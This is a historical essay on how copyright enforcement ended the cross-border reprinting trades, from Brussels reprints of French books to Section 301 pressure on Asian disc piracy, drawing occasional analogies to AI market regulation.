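The printers became very fast. One large firm, Meline, Cans, reprinted a Victor Hugo book in under 40 hours. Others collected a novel's instalments from French newspapers and published the whole book before its French publisher did.

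### Why French border controls failed

France banned unauthorised reprints of French books from its territory. In the 1840s its customs officers tightened their checks on the northern border. They treated almost any Belgian book as suspect and demanded certificates to prove otherwise. Bulté gives figures for Belgium's exports of reprints.

| Year | Total exports (kg) | To France (kg) | France's share |
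|---|---|---|---|
| 1836 | 90,447 | 21,470 | 24% |
| 1841 | 152,284 | 34,874 | 23% |
| 1846 | 192,620 | 12,095 | 6% |
| 1851 | 294,545 | 16,641 | 6% |

The figures come from a customs category that included reprints of books no longer in copyright, and some of the totals after 1839 are estimates. France could lawfully import these reprints, so its column shows mostly legal trade. The stricter checks may therefore have hurt honest exporters more than smugglers, although French printers had also begun to undercut the Belgians on classics.

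A Belgian depot in Algiers, which supplied Africa, also smuggled books into the south of France. Travellers such as Hugo, who bought reprints of his own works in Brussels in 1837, carried copies home in their luggage. Bulté nevertheless thinks smuggling into France was always small in scale.

The Belgians didn't need French customers. Their exports more than tripled between 1836 and 1851, mostly because of sales to Britain, the German states and Italy. They also sold to South America, and *Pirataria e mercado livreiro no Rio de Janeiro* (Schapochnik, 2016) studies a "Belgian-French bookshop" open in Rio de Janeiro from 1843 to 1851. France's share of these exports peaked at about the share of the world AI market that Siegmann and Anderljung attribute to the EU. A producer can lose a market of that size and keep growing if it can still sell to the rest of the world.

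French publishers had one legal remedy inside the Netherlands, a law of 1817 that protected a foreign book if its owner had it printed locally or found a local co-publisher. They apparently never used it, and Bulté could not discover why.

### Closing the other markets

French diplomacy at first failed to stop the Belgian reprints. In the early 1820s the writer Chateaubriand visited Brussels, where a printer gave him a pirated copy of his novel *Atala*. He complained to the French king, who asked William I to stop the piracy, but William did nothing. In 1840 a Belgian politician proposed that French publishers take the French and Belgian markets and leave the rest of the world to Brussels, but France did not reply.

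France then tried to close the markets where the Belgians sold their books. In 1843 it signed a copyright treaty with the Kingdom of Sardinia, which included Turin and Genoa. Printers there had supplied reprints to all of Italy. The treaty barred those printers from copying new French books, but the Belgians took over their customers. Belgium's recorded exports of reprints to the Italian states rose from about 1,000 kg in 1841 to more than 20,000 kg in 1846 and 66,000 kg in 1851.

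The next treaties were a greater threat to Brussels reprinters. In 1851 France reached agreements with Portugal, Hanover and Britain, and Britain was buying almost a third of Belgium's exported reprints.

On 28 March 1852 France went further and made it a crime to pirate foreign works on French soil, or to sell or export the pirated copies, whether or not the author's country protected French writers in return. IPRMENTLAW's *A French Kiss for International Copyright* reproduces the decree and a report in which the justice minister argued that it was unjust to protect a foreigner's land and goods in France but not his books.

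The decree also had practical advantages. French printers had been copying foreign books, and in the 1830s a French commission had advised that France could hardly ask other countries to stop while its own printers continued. Some states offered protection to any country that protected their authors, so France could now qualify without another negotiation. Bulté writes that the decree automatically closed the British and Prussian markets to Belgian reprints of French books, although the 1851 treaty already covered Britain.

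Alcide Darras, a French lawyer writing in 1887, credited the decree with much more. He counted four French copyright conventions between 1841 and 1852 and 57 treaties by 1865. But several of the early ones were with very small states. In the year and a half after August 1852, France signed with Spain and eight German states, among them Reuss and Schwarzburg-Sondershausen. France was also negotiating trade agreements in those years and could offer lower tariffs in exchange for copyright. The decree probably made these talks easier, but the number of treaties is weak evidence that its generosity persuaded other states to sign.

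### Why Belgium signed

Belgium and France had begun discussing a new trade agreement in December 1850, more than a year before the decree, and France insisted on including copyright. The existing trade treaty was due to expire in August 1852, and the coal, iron and linen that Belgium sold to France were worth far more to Belgium than reprinted novels. Many Belgians also feared that Louis-Napoléon, who had seized power in Paris in December 1851, might annex their country. "We are the weaker party," Belgium's negotiator Firmin Rogier wrote to his brother Charles, who led the government.

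France and Belgium signed a copyright convention on 22 August 1852. *Convention pour la garantie réciproque de la propriété artistique et littéraire* (Chambre des Représentants, 1854) contains the Belgian government's explanation of the terms to parliament. Each country would give the other's authors the protection it gave its own and seize pirated copies, including those in transit to a third country. The convention let a French publisher take a Brussels printer to a Belgian court under Belgian law, which French customs enforcement could not have made possible.

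The printers got time to adjust. They could keep selling their existing stock once officials had listed and stamped it. They could finish any series they had already started if they paid the French publisher 10% of the price of each volume. Anyone who owned printing plates had a year to print up to 1,500 more copies on the same terms.

Belgium also gained cheaper access to the French market, as France in effect traded lower tariffs for copyright protection. The French duty on Belgian books fell from as much as 160 francs per 100 kg to 20, and the duty on hops from 72 francs to 40. France agreed to admit some Belgian cotton cloth that it had previously banned.

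Even so, the convention did not take effect for almost two years. The governments had agreed to wait for a full trade treaty, and in September 1852 France demanded that Belgium first renew the old one. Belgium refused, and France raised its duties on Belgian coal and iron. The two sides settled in February 1854, and the convention took effect on 12 May.

Britain made a similar bargain with Belgium. According to a later report to the Chambre des Représentants, Britain refused to lower its duties on Belgian books until Belgium recognised the rights of foreign authors. The two countries signed a copyright convention in August 1854.

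### Did the treaty kill the trade or bury it?

Brussels had a last boom during the delay, when reprinting was still legal and the printers could complete their series and print extra copies from their plates. Government figures later published in the Chambre des Représentants' *Convention conclue entre la Belgique et la France* (1861) put Belgian exports of books of all kinds at about 366,000 kg in 1851 and about 448,000 kg in 1854. Exports then fell to 320,000 kg in 1855 and just over 200,000 kg in 1856. According to Bulté, the printers made no new reprints of protected French books in 1855 and were only selling off their stock.

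Some contemporaries thought the trade was already dying when Belgium signed. Gervais Charpentier had started selling small, cheap editions in Paris in 1838, and printers in Tours and Limoges had more mechanical presses than all of Belgium. The Brussels firms had also ruined each other through competition. By one count, ten competing Belgian editions of *The Three Musketeers* and its sequel appeared. Two of the three largest companies closed in 1846, and exports of reprints fell by more than half between 1845 and 1848.

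In 1854 the Belgian government told parliament that the reprint industry had shrunk and now mostly printed light fiction. But it wanted parliament to approve the copyright convention, so it had good reason to make the loss look small. Bulté disputes the decline, pointing out that exports reached a record in 1851.

Both descriptions fit the figures. Bulté estimates that a kilogram of reprints was worth about 10 francs in the mid-1840s but only 4 or 5 by 1851. At those prices, exports in 1851 brought in only about half as much as in 1845, although they weighed slightly more. Cheap French books and the price war had made the trade much less valuable, but the surviving printers had lower costs and could still make a profit. Their exports more than doubled between 1848 and 1851, even though Charpentier's editions had by then been on sale for a decade. Competition made the industry easier for Belgium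 to give up, but without the treaty it is much harder to explain why new reprints suddenly stopped after May 1854.

Belgian printers did better than they had feared. Brussels had 708 printing workers in 1852 and 777 in 1861, and Belgium's book exports had recovered to about 295,000 kg by 1860. The government told the Chambre des Représentants that these exports were now mainly original works and books out of copyright. France's share of them rose from about a ninth in 1853 to more than two-fifths in 1860. Brussels firms also published French writers whom Napoleon III had censored or exiled, and in 1862 one firm published the original edition of Hugo's *Les Misérables*.

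### The German states

The German states had the same problem on a smaller scale. They shared a language but not a copyright law, so a printer in one state could copy a book from another and send the copies back over a nearby border. The treaty that created the German Confederation in 1815 promised common rules on reprinting, but the members could not agree on them.

From 1827, Prussia therefore signed agreements with about 30 other German states, in which each side promised to treat the other's authors like its own. This gave a Berlin author little help in a state that barely protected its own writers. In 1837, 22 years after the original promise, the Confederation adopted its first common minimum of ten years' protection. In 1845 it extended this to 30 years after the author's death.

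Foreign books needed separate treaties. In 1854 the Belgian government told the Chambre des Représentants that German printers had once copied English books on a large scale. Prussia signed a copyright treaty with Britain in 1846, and Saxony and other states joined it. The government said the German trade in authorised editions and out-of-copyright books then grew larger than the old unauthorised trade. The government had a treaty to defend, and this example helped its case. But Bernhard Tauchnitz of Leipzig, one of the best-known German publishers of English books, had started paying English authors in 1843, before any treaty required it.

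### From many treaties to one

By the 1860s Europe had dozens of copyright treaties, but authors found them hard to use. Under the Franco-Belgian convention, a Paris publisher had to register each book and deposit a copy within three months of publication to be protected in Belgium. An author's control over translations lasted only five years. The convention was to run for ten years, after which either government could end it, so protection in Belgium depended partly on relations between the two countries over coal.

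Writers and publishers began to campaign for a general treaty. More than 300 delegates met in Brussels in 1858 for a congress on literary and artistic property, and praised the French decree of 1852. In 1878, Victor Hugo helped found an international authors' association, which pressed governments to act. Ten states signed the Berne Convention on 9 September 1886: Belgium, France, Germany, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. It took effect on 5 December 1887.

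The convention kept national treatment from the earlier treaties, although members generally did not have to protect a foreign book for longer than its own country did. An author who had completed the formalities at home did not have to repeat them in other member states.

National treatment does not raise low standards, so the convention also set minimum rules, but the first ones were modest. In 1886 members had to give authors control over translations for ten years. They did not agree to protect foreign authors without formalities until 1908, or to require protection for 50 years after the author's death until 1948. Any member can veto a change to the main rules, and members have not agreed on a substantive revision since 1971.

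The countries with the most to lose from the Berne Convention stayed out of it. The United States, whose publishers still reprinted British books freely, did not join until 1989, and the Netherlands did not join until 1912. In 1899 the Dutch publisher Albertus Willem Sijthoff, who had made his name with translated books, warned Queen Wilhelmina in a letter that the convention would hold back the country's printing industry. Russia and Austria-Hungary also stayed out.

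Members of the Berne Convention had little to threaten non-members with. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the convention did not restrict trade with non-members. It even protected books by non-members' authors if the books were first published in a member state, so a country could stay out, keep reprinting, and still enjoy some of the benefits. Members did not give themselves the right to reduce this protection until 1914.

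Berne therefore did little to end the trades it is often associated with. Dublin's reprinters had disappeared more than 80 years earlier, and Brussels's more than 30. The convention made existing agreements simpler, harder to abandon in a tariff dispute, and easier for other countries to join.

### Years from rule to change

The table counts from the date of each measure to the first clear evidence that the printers had changed what they did.

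| Measure | What the printers did | Time to change |
|---|---|---|
| British import ban, 1739 | Kept printing; sold in Ireland and America, and smuggled | None in 62 years |
| British copyright extended to Ireland, 1801 | Stopped reprinting; booksellers imported instead | Under 10 years, probably much less |
| French border controls, from 1815 | Kept printing; sold mostly to other countries | None in almost 40 years |
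| Franco-Sardinian treaty, 1843 | Sardinian printers lost the trade to Belgian ones | About 3 years |
| Franco-Belgian convention, signed 1852 | Reprinted faster until May 1854, then stopped | Under 3 years from signing; under 1 from entry into force |

The Irish estimate is the least exact, because the import figures cover 1807–11 and the commissioners did not report until 1821.

The last row shows a short time only because it starts after Belgium had agreed to a treaty. France first complained about the Brussels printers in the early 1820s, and the two countries signed the treaty about 30 years later. It took effect almost two years after that, and the printers stopped in less than a year.

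## Why American reprinting of British books lasted until 1891

France could make Belgium give up reprinting because Belgium needed French customers for its coal, iron and linen. Britain had no comparable leverage over the United States, where publishers openly built large businesses by reprinting English novels without owning the rights. British governments offered equal treatment, banned the reprints, and then let colonies import them for a fee. American reprinting continued for more than fifty years after the first of these attempts.

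### A law that left foreign books free to copy

The first federal copyright law, passed on 31 May 1790, protected books, maps and charts by American citizens and residents. It stated that it did not prohibit importing, selling or reprinting foreigners' works. *Report on Intellectual Property Rights* (2024), which reproduces a 2002 study by the economic historian Zorina Khan, explains that the United States imported far more literature than it exported, so protecting foreigners would have sent royalties abroad. Import duties on books, which reached 25%, gave readers another reason to buy American-printed copies.

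Charles Dickens toured the United States in 1842, asked his audiences to support copyright for foreign authors, and then wrote *American Notes* about the trip. American reprinters sold 50,000 copies of the book in two days and paid him nothing, according to American Heritage's *Copywrong*. In a letter that year, he wrote that he had "no hope, whatever, of stopping American Piracy in this Generation" (quoted in Khan 2024, *Copyrighting the Cultural Revolution in China and America*).

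Congress treated foreign inventors much better than foreign authors. Within a few decades of independence it let them take out American patents, and the United States joined the international patent treaty in 1887, a year after it declined to sign the Berne Convention. Americans held more patents than people of any other country and wanted protection abroad, but they had much less to gain from a copyright treaty.

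### How publishers ran a copyright system without a law

The first American firm to reprint an English novel might have only a few days, or even hours, before a rival published its own edition. From about 1850 the larger publishers dealt with this through a custom they called the courtesy of the trade. *Courtesy Paratexts* (Spoo, 2017) reconstructs its rules from letters, court records and trade journals.

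A publisher claimed a foreign book by announcing it. Later, a claim also required an agreement with the author or the advance sheets, printed pages that the author or his London publisher sold before publication. Other firms left a claimed book alone. A firm that had published and paid an author also had first refusal of that author's next book. In 1870 Harper & Brothers announced a work by the French critic Hippolyte Taine. Henry Holt wrote to ask whether his firm's earlier editions of Taine entitled him to it, and the Harpers withdrew.

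If a polite letter failed, the injured firm could complain in the trade press, refuse to deal with the offender, undercut its prices or reprint its authors in return, but it couldn't sue. In 1865 two firms went to court over the right to publish an edition of Dickens, which one of them valued at about $30,000. The court ruled that the right depended entirely on other publishers' willingness to respect it, and that enforcing it would go against "the settled policy of Congress".

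Some foreign authors were paid well under this system. The Harpers paid Dickens £1,250 for the magazine rights to *Great Expectations* and £2,000 for *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. But one publisher estimated in 1876 that advance sheets usually sold for between £25 and £100. Scholars still disagree about how much authors lost. Stephen Breyer wrote that many English writers earned more from American advance sheets than from royalties at home. Liebowitz (2016), in *Paradise Lost or Fantasy Island*, examined the leading publishers' payments and found that many authors received nothing, and the rest received considerably less than they would have earned under copyright.

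Liebowitz also found that publishers paid little or nothing until the leading firms agreed not to compete for the same books. This suggests publishers were mainly paying for freedom from competition, which only their rivals could give them.

The arrangement depended on a small group of publishers, and Spoo counts ten major firms that observed it in the 1870s. New publishers had no foreign authors of their own to protect, and they could raise capital quickly by reprinting other firms' books. Voluntary commitments among today's leading AI developers could fail in the same way if customers choose cheaper rivals that never made them.

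### What Britain offered

In February 1837, Senator Henry Clay presented Congress with a petition from more than fifty British authors asking for copyright in the United States. He introduced a bill to grant their request, but Congress didn't pass it. The next year, Parliament passed an act allowing the British government to offer other countries reciprocal copyright protection.

Britain and the United States signed a copyright treaty in 1853, but the Senate never approved it. *Authors, Publishers and Politicians* (Barnes, 1974), a history of these negotiations, has a chapter titled "Bribery, or the Necessary Expenses of Congressional Action". The British minister in Washington tried again to negotiate a treaty in 1869. By 1875 Congress had received more than 100 petitions about international copyright, including some from well-known Americans such as Harriet Beecher Stowe and Henry Wadsworth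 Longfellow.

According to *How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation* (Rothchild, 2024), American publishers were the main opponents of copyright for foreign authors from the 1830s onwards. They didn't want to pay royalties to British authors, and they were even more afraid that copyright would let British publishers compete in the American market. Reciprocity offered the publishers nothing, because the benefits would go to American authors with readers in Britain, and there were not yet many such authors.

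Britain also gave away part of what it was offering. In 1868 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that American authors had copyright throughout the British Empire if they were anywhere in it when their book was first published in London. Canada's finance minister, John Rose, pointed out that they now had only to "cross the St. Lawrence for a day". France's 1852 decree already covered Americans, so they could get protection in both Britain and France while the United States protected no foreigners.

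### The 1842 ban and the duty that raised almost nothing

The Copyright Amendment Act 1842 made it an offence anywhere in the British dominions to import or sell foreign reprints of protected British books. A customs law passed the same year banned such reprints from the United Kingdom even for personal use, and Parliament extended that ban to the colonies in 1845. *Commentary on Foreign Reprints Act 1847* (Deazley, 2008) describes what followed.

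The ban did little harm to American reprinters, who had a large market at home, but it annoyed readers in the North American colonies. Nova Scotia's assembly complained that a book costing £1 11s. 6d. in London typically cost 1s. 3d. as an American reprint, about one twenty-fifth of the price. British readers who couldn't afford the original could join a circulating library, but the colonists lived too far apart for that. The assembly asked to import the reprints and pay a duty that would go to the authors. The colonial secretary, Lord Stanley, refused, calling copyright a principle "not of expediency but of justice".

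The government that took office in 1846 was more willing to let the colonies manage their own affairs. Parliament passed the Foreign Reprints Act 1847 in less than three weeks. The Act allowed the government to lift the import ban for any colony that made acceptable provision for British authors. Nova Scotia and New Brunswick quickly set a 20% duty, and Canada later charged 12.5%. Nineteen colonies eventually took part.

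In the ten years to 1876, the 12.5% duty on reprints raised £1,155 for all British copyright owners together. The Harpers had paid Dickens more than that for *Great Expectations* alone. Canada contributed £1,084 of the total, and seven colonies paid nothing. Canada's contribution corresponds to less than £900 worth of declared reprints a year, in a country of more than three million people.

Smugglers could carry books across a border some 3,000 miles long, and colonial customs officers had little reason to search for reprints on behalf of authors in London. The ban worked no better in Australia, where American reprints remained illegal because no colony adopted the duty. The writer William Howitt saw them everywhere he went there in the early 1850s, and no customs officer ever asked to look in his luggage.

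In 1870, the publishers Thomas Longman and John Murray asked the government to repeal the 1847 Act. They argued that it had given American reprinters a larger market and therefore a reason to oppose a treaty. The Act remained in force until 1911.

### Canada, the Belford brothers and Mark Twain

Under the 1847 Act, Canadians could import American reprints of British books, but Canadian printers couldn't print their own. From 1868 Canada asked Britain to let its printers reprint British books for a fixed payment to the author. Rose argued that Canadian competition would push American publishers towards a treaty. The Board of Trade in London feared that cheap Canadian copies smuggled into the United States would instead discourage Washington from signing one. When Canada passed a licensing law anyway in 1872, Britain refused its assent.

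In 1875 Britain and Canada reached a compromise in which Canada would protect British authors who published a Canadian edition, and Britain would keep those cheaper editions out of its own market. By January 1877, authors had approved Canadian editions of 31 British works. A Board of Trade official told a royal commission that these cost much less than the British originals and seemed to have displaced the American reprints of the same books. He was defending his own department's policy, and 31 books is a small number. Still, cheap legal editions may have done more to displace American reprints in two years than the ban and the duty had in more than thirty.

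American authors fared worse in Canada. In the summer of 1876, Charles Belford and two younger brothers, who had set up a publishing firm in Toronto, reprinted Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* from the London edition, months before Twain's American publisher had the book ready. They sold their copies on both sides of the border. Twain estimated that this one reprint cost him $10,000.

Twain complained about reprinters in Toronto, as Dickens had about those in New York. In 1881 he protected *The Prince and the Pauper* by staying in Montreal while a London firm published it. British authors could get around American law by finding an American co-author to register the copyright. The biologist T. H. Huxley planned to use "a young Yankee friend" for this. These methods were most useful to well-known authors who could arrange publication in two countries at once.

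### Why Congress finally acted

American authors had long complained that publishers had to pay them for a novel but could reprint a British one for nothing. In 1883 reformers founded the American Copyright League, which raised money through public readings. Twain and Louisa May Alcott wrote to *The Century*, a leading magazine, in support of international copyright, and President Grover Cleveland asked Congress for a law in December 1885. But well-known authors had been making similar requests for decades, so their lobbying doesn't explain why Congress acted when it did.

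The established publishers' position had changed more. In the 1870s new firms began selling English novels as flimsy paperbacks. George Munro's Seaside Library, launched in 1877, charged 10 or 20 cents for a novel. These firms ignored trade courtesy, and its penalties had little effect on them because they had few agreements with authors to disrupt. Roberts Brothers of Boston had paid the English poet Jean Ingelow for 17 years when John W. Lovell of New York reprinted her poems in 1880. Roberts Brothers could only ask booksellers not to stock his edition.

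Holt paid Thomas Hardy a 10% royalty until other firms' reprints made Hardy's novels unprofitable. Appleton paid Rhoda Broughton, a popular Welsh novelist, $1,000 for each book until competition made this difficult in the 1880s. Once private agreements no longer stopped rivals from reprinting the same books, firms that had profited from the lack of copyright had a reason to want it.

Printers still feared that a copyright law would let London publishers ship finished books to America. In 1885 Senator Joseph Hawley introduced a bill to protect foreign authors without requiring their books to be made in the United States, but it failed. The bill that passed, named after Senator Jonathan Chace, gave a foreign book copyright only if its type was set in the United States and it was published there no later than anywhere else. The typesetters' unions then supported it.

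Clay's 1837 bill already required an American edition, but this concession to the printing trade was not enough while publishers opposed the bill. By 1891, authors, the older publishers and printers all wanted the law. American writers also had more readers abroad by then, which made foreign copyright more valuable. Britain had little to do with these changes.

President Benjamin Harrison signed the International Copyright Act on 3 March 1891. It protected foreign authors only if their countries gave American authors reciprocal protection, and the president had to proclaim which countries qualified. Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland qualified on the day the Act took effect, 1 July, and Germany followed in April 1892.

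### Did reprinting hurt Americans?

In *Does Copyright Piracy Pay* (2004), Khan tested the claim that the lack of foreign copyright had harmed American readers, writers and publishers. She collected 2,658 book prices and about 1,500 profit margins from 1832 to 1858, partly from a large publisher's accounts, and information on 1,367 literary authors active between 1790 and 1920. She used regressions to compare books by American and foreign authors that were of the same type and cost about the same to make.

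In the price data, American authors' books were cheaper than foreign authors' books, even though publishers had to pay for the American books and could reprint the foreign ones for free. This is evidence against the idea that free British titles undercut American ones. But the data end in 1858, almost twenty years before Munro's ten-cent novels, so they can't be used to judge whether the authors who complained in the 1880s were right.

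Khan found no evidence that the lack of foreign copyright discouraged Americans from becoming writers. Two-thirds of the writers of best-selling fiction between 1790 and 1829 were foreign, but Americans became more successful after the 1830s, long before the law changed. Publishers also offered American writers better terms over the century, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that free competition was ruining them. Americans wrote two of the top ten best sellers in 1895 and nine of the top ten in 1910. That rise followed the 1891 Act, but Khan thinks it may have been a continuation of the earlier trend as the American market grew.

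Publishers' profits don't seem to have suffered either, at least before 1858. That may be partly because trade courtesy was already developing and protected large firms from some of the competition that copyright would have prevented.

The Act disappointed authors in both countries, who had expected to earn much more from it. According to *Report on Intellectual Property Rights*, some British writers realised they may even have gained from the old system. Reprints had made them famous in America, and Dickens and Anthony Trollope earned a good deal there from lectures, though this was little help to authors whose American readers would not pay to hear them speak.

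Khan concludes that the United States benefited from piracy and changed its law when economic development made copyright more useful. She bases this conclusion on American gains and losses, but British authors, who had no vote in Congress, bore much of the cost.

### How quickly the reprinters stopped

Congress took 54 years to pass a law after Clay presented the British petition, but the change for new books was then fast. A foreign author registered a work under the Act on 3 July 1891, two days after it took effect. Anyone who reprinted a registered book without permission could now face a lawsuit in an American court. Hardy's American publishers paid him royalties again after the Act.

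The new rule worked within months for authors who could meet its conditions, but it left many British books unprotected. Publishers of cheap editions could keep reprinting any British book that had come out before July 1891. An unknown British novelist who couldn't find an American publisher in time also got no protection.

### The long life of the manufacturing clause

The requirement to make books in the United States, known as the manufacturing clause, lasted almost a century. At first it became stricter.

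| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1891 | A book needed type set in the United States, or plates made from such type |
| 1909 | Printing and binding also had to take place there, but foreign books in other languages became exempt |
| 1955 | Most English-language books by foreigners became exempt under a new treaty, if they carried a copyright notice |
| 1982 | Congress postponed the clause's planned expiry, overriding President Reagan's veto |
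| 1986 | The clause expired on 1 July |

The clause requiring American printing for copyright allowed some reprinting to continue long after 1891. James Joyce published *Ulysses* in Paris in 1922 but couldn't have it printed lawfully in the United States, where courts considered it obscene. In the 1920s a New York publisher, Samuel Roth, printed parts of it in his magazine without Joyce's permission. In 1965 Ace Books published an unauthorised paperback of J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, arguing that Tolkien's American publisher had imported too many British-printed copies to keep the copyright.

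Tolkien defended himself much as Roberts Brothers had in 1880. He put a statement on the authorised paperback asking readers who believed in courtesy to living authors to buy it instead of Ace's edition. Readers criticised Ace so heavily that it agreed to pay him and not to reprint the book. Spoo treats the episode as a late example of the 19th-century system, which could still work when a publisher's reputation was at risk.

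Foreign governments objected to the clause as a trade barrier. In 1984 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade upheld the European Community's complaint that extending the clause broke the agreement's rules. Congress let the clause lapse two years later.

### Joining Berne a century late

The manufacturing clause and the requirement to register books had kept the United States out of the Berne Convention, which protects authors without such formalities. But American publishers could claim its protection by publishing a book in Britain or Canada at the same time as at home.

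In 1955 the United States also joined the Universal Copyright Convention, a less demanding treaty. The country had become important enough for others to write a second treaty that suited it. The convention required national treatment but let members insist on a copyright notice. *Copyright, International* notes that France, West Germany and Japan joined too, although they already belonged to Berne. American authors could now get protection in those countries while Congress kept much of its own system.

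The drawback of this arrangement became clear in 1967, when Berne's members agreed at a conference in Stockholm to give developing countries easier terms for using foreign works. American publishers, who relied on simultaneous publication for Berne protection, were alarmed, but their government had no vote in the Berne Union. Publishers and authors had also spent decades arranging editions in two countries at once, and those who failed to do so could lose protection abroad.

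The United States finally joined the Berne Convention on 1 March 1989. By then it was a major exporter of books, films and software, and was threatening trade sanctions against countries where they were copied. To qualify, it stopped making copyright depend on a printed notice. The convention also requires members to protect authors' moral rights, such as the right to object to a distorted version of their work, but the United States passed no general law on these rights.

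The century-long delay in protecting foreign authors' copyright gave American readers cheap books and American printers guaranteed work. Foreign authors who had not met American copyright formalities waited even longer, until Congress restored copyright to many of their works in 1994. The Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to do so in 2012.

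## Did trade sanctions change offshore copying in Asia?

By the time the United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, it had spent several years trying to stop other countries from copying American works without permission, as its own printers had once copied foreign ones. American record companies, film studios and software firms complained about copiers in Asia, many of whom broke no local law. Washington couldn't fine them, and an import ban would have missed the copies they sold at home or in Africa and the Middle East. It therefore threatened other exports from the copiers' countries, much as France had used Belgium's coal and iron exports as leverage.

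### How Section 301 works

Section 301 is the law behind the recent American threats over digital rules. It lets the US government investigate a foreign trade practice, negotiate about it and impose tariffs if the talks fail. In 1984 Congress extended the law to cover weak protection of intellectual property, which includes copyrights, patents and trademarks. It also tied benefits under the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), which let developing countries export many goods to the United States duty-free, to such protection. *Milestones of the International Intellectual Property Alliance* (IIPA, 2004) credits these changes to lobbying by the copyright industries, which founded the alliance in 1984 to press for more.

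A second extension in 1988, known as Special 301, added a timetable, described in *Special 301 and Taiwan* (Chang, 1994). Each year the US Trade Representative (USTR) names the countries that do the most harm "priority foreign countries". The USTR then normally has 30 days to open an investigation and six months, or nine with an extension, to negotiate a settlement. After that it may restrict imports from any industry in the country. Countries with less serious problems go on a "priority watch list" or a "watch list", which carry no penalty but serve as a warning that one may follow.

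Suppose copiers in a country earn $50 million a year from pirated cassettes, and American tariffs would cost its shirt factories $500 million. The threat of tariffs gives the government a strong reason to act against the copiers, even if it had been happy to leave them alone. But it only has to do enough to satisfy American officials, and passing a law is the step they can most easily check.

### Singapore and South Korea

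Singapore exported more than 35 million counterfeit music tapes in 1984, according to a record industry official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Puts on the Pressure to Erase Status as Haven*. The maximum penalty was a $1,000 fine and a year in jail.

American officials raised copyright in November 1985, during a review of Singapore's GSP benefits. *Singapore and International Law* (1988) reproduces the understanding they reached with Singapore in September 1986. The Americans would recommend relaxing the limits on duty-free imports of 16 Singaporean products if Singapore passed a copyright act by the end of the year. They also listed the changes they wanted in the draft, such as making it a crime to possess infringing copies. When Singapore looked likely to miss the deadline, they warned that a delay would reduce the trade benefits on offer.

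Singapore's parliament passed the copyright act on 26 January 1987, and it took effect in April, according to *Singapore* (Ng-Loy, 2008). Singapore's reward for passing it started in July. Less than seven months later, the United States announced that it would withdraw all of Singapore's benefits under the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) from January 1989, which affected about $1.7 billion of exports. American officials denied that the benefits had ever depended on the act. Singapore still kept the act, although its trade minister said that in any future deal there was "no telling if the US will respect the agreement".

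Enforcement in Singapore took longer. In 2000 USTR kept the country on its watch list, complaining that shops openly sold pirated discs and that the government left copyright owners to pay for most investigations and prosecutions. The police set up a specialist unit that year. In 2005 investigators raided three disc factories over pirate exports, but IIPA complained in its *2007 Special 301* (2007) that nobody had been charged.

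South Korea had a copyright act from 1957, but *Copyright Law in the Republic of Korea* (Youm) quotes a Korean expert who called it "like a dead law" because the authorities almost never enforced it. On 4 November 1985, USTR opened an investigation into South Korea, the first under Section 301 to concern intellectual property. The two governments announced a settlement in July 1986, along with another that opened Korea's $5 billion insurance market to American companies (Reagan Library (1986)).

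Korea promised a new copyright law by 1 July 1987 and membership of the Universal Copyright Convention soon afterwards. Under the text of the settlement, *Korea Intellectual Property Rights & Insurance Understandings*, it also agreed to deny or revoke the registration of any printer who copied American works from the previous ten years. A printer could therefore lose his business without an American publisher having to sue.

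The new law took effect on the agreed date, 20 months after the investigation began. But Korea was on the priority watch list in 1993, and again in USTR's *2000 Special 301 Report*.

### Taiwan's annual deadline

Taiwan strengthened its copyright law in 1985, but USTR (1992) still called it "a center for copyright piracy". Taiwan could hardly ignore the complaint, because it sold the United States $9.4 billion more than it bought that year.

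Taiwan's legislature passed a new copyright bill in May 1992, about a month after USTR named Taiwan a priority foreign country. The bill had been stuck for eighteen months, and Taiwan Today (1992) attributed the vote mainly to the threat of sanctions. In 1993 USTR gave Taiwan until 31 July to act on further complaints, and the ruling party pushed through a cable television law on 16 July.

The 1992 law gave booksellers two years to sell off their pirated books, just as the Franco-Belgian convention had let Brussels printers sell theirs. Booksellers who still sold them after June 1994 faced heavy fines and up to two years in jail. Taiwan Today reported that publishers organised a giant sale before the deadline and that most complied readily. They planned to destroy the remaining books, possibly millions of them.

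Taiwan had less success with discs. IIPA's *2001 Special 301 Report* (2001) estimated that piracy there cost American copyright industries $557.1 million in 2000, after three years of large increases, and blamed the government for failing to control disc factories. According to the law firm Shay & Partners in *Draft Amendments to Copyright Law and Optical Media Law* (2003), Taiwan's government passed laws, raided suspected copiers and announced its progress every year in the months before USTR published its lists in April. The raids are therefore weak evidence of what happened during the rest of the year.

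Taiwan opened a specialist intellectual property court in 2008, and in 2009 the United States removed Taiwan from its trade watch lists and presented it as a success. *A Model or a Symbol* (Chang 2013) compared criminal sentences from before and after the court opened and found no evidence that judges had become harsher. Taiwan had become a democracy during those years, and its judges had gained independence. Even under pressure from Washington, the government could no longer pressure them in the same way, so they could keep sentencing as they always had.

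### China's disc factories

The US Trade Representative named China a priority foreign country in April 1991. Under threat of tariffs, China signed an agreement in January 1992 to protect foreign works and software, and it joined the Berne Convention that October.

Chinese factories then began pressing pirated CDs in large numbers. American officials counted 29 plants that could make about 75 million discs a year, and estimated that the Chinese market could absorb about 5 million. In February 1995 the United States announced 100% tariffs on more than $1 billion of Chinese goods. China announced tariffs of its own, and the two governments settled on the day the American tariffs were due to start. The factories kept running, and in 1996 the United States threatened China again, this time over as much as $2 billion of trade.

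According to IIPA, China closed 15 pirate CD factories and "virtually shut down" exports of pirated discs after the second settlement, in June 1996. IIPA had reason to present its campaign as a success, but also to keep complaining if the exports had continued. This is probably the clearest case in Asia of a tariff threat changing what offshore producers did. The change came five years after the first threat and four years after China had agreed to change its law.

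Copying for Chinese customers hardly changed. *Trade Losses Due to Copyright Piracy*, a table of industry estimates, put the pirated share of the Chinese market in 2001 at 88% for films, 90% for music and 92% for business software. Some of the export trade may also have moved elsewhere. Disc piracy in Taiwan grew in the years just after China closed its factories, much as Belgian printers had taken over the Italian market from Sardinian ones. An investigator quoted in O'Neill's *Intellectual Property Protection in Thailand* described a similar movement of counterfeiting in general, from Hong Kong in the late 1960s to Taiwan in the late 1970s and then to Thailand.

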